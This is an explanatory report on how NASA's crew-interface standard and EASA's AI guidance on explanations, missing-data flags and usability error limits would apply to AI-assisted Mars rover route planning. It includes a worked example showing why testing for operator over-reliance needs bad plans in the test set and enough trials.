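NASA already requires explanations in systems that advise astronauts. Its human-system standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers equipment that crews use in space, so it would not automatically apply to a Mars rover team on Earth. Several of the requirements in NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* (2025) still match the needs of that team closely:

- Decision aids must provide explanations and rationales, and show the consequences of possible actions.
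- They must tell the operator when a problem is beyond their capability.
- Displays must mark data that are stale, missing, unavailable or unknown.
- Automated systems must show their projected future state. NASA's examples include the uncertainty in a comparison of battery power with the distance still to travel.
- Automated systems must record their performance and make the records available to the crew and the ground.

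NASA reasons that operators need to know why a system recommends an action, and what the action would lead to, to make an informed decision. It adds that the explanation should not significantly disrupt the operator's task.

The rules on limits and missing data would help with some of the faults in rover planning, but not all. Under these rules, a system can mark an expected reading as missing or report that it lacks the information to help. At Perseverance's sand corridor, the orbital data had no gaps and Claude could produce a route without the ground-level images, so a team could have followed the rules and still left the driver unaware that better images existed.

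The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance for aircraft and air traffic systems. In a summary of its approach, EASA says that users need information about a system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should suit the operational context. It also warns that a person placed "in the loop" still needs training, clear responsibility, suitable alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems.

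EASA published detailed proposals on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposals cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation. A separate EASA draft extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. This is closer to how a rover's onboard planner operates.

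For testing, NASA's standard is more specific. In the revision that NASA (2026) approved in July, interfaces must stay within these limits when people try them out:

| Type of error | Maximum observed rate |
|---|---|
| Errors that could lead to a catastrophe | 0% |
| Other errors, as a share of one user's steps in a task | 5% |
| Other errors, as a share of users who get a particular step wrong | 10% |

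If a potentially catastrophic error occurs, the developers must find the cause, fix it and repeat the test. Mental workload ratings must be no higher than 3 on the ten-point Bedford scale in normal conditions, or 6 when part of the system has failed. NASA also sets a minimum score for user satisfaction.

These limits apply to errors caused by the interface's design, including errors caused by inadequate information. Accepting a bad plan because the display left out an important fact seems to qualify. But the limits protect against over-reliance only if the test includes bad plans, because otherwise an operator who accepts every plan makes no errors.

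Suppose the test contains 100 plans, five of them bad but not dangerous, and each decision counts as one step. If every operator accepts every plan, each gets 5 percent of the steps wrong, which is within the first limit for ordinary errors. But they all get the same five steps wrong, and the other limit permits only 10 percent of operators to get any given step wrong. A team that reported only the average error rate per person would miss this problem.

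Testing the zero limit for catastrophic errors also requires enough trials. If 20 operators each judge one dangerous plan and all of them reject it, the interface meets the limit, but the true rate at which operators accept such plans could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, about 300 operators would each have to judge one such plan and all reject it.
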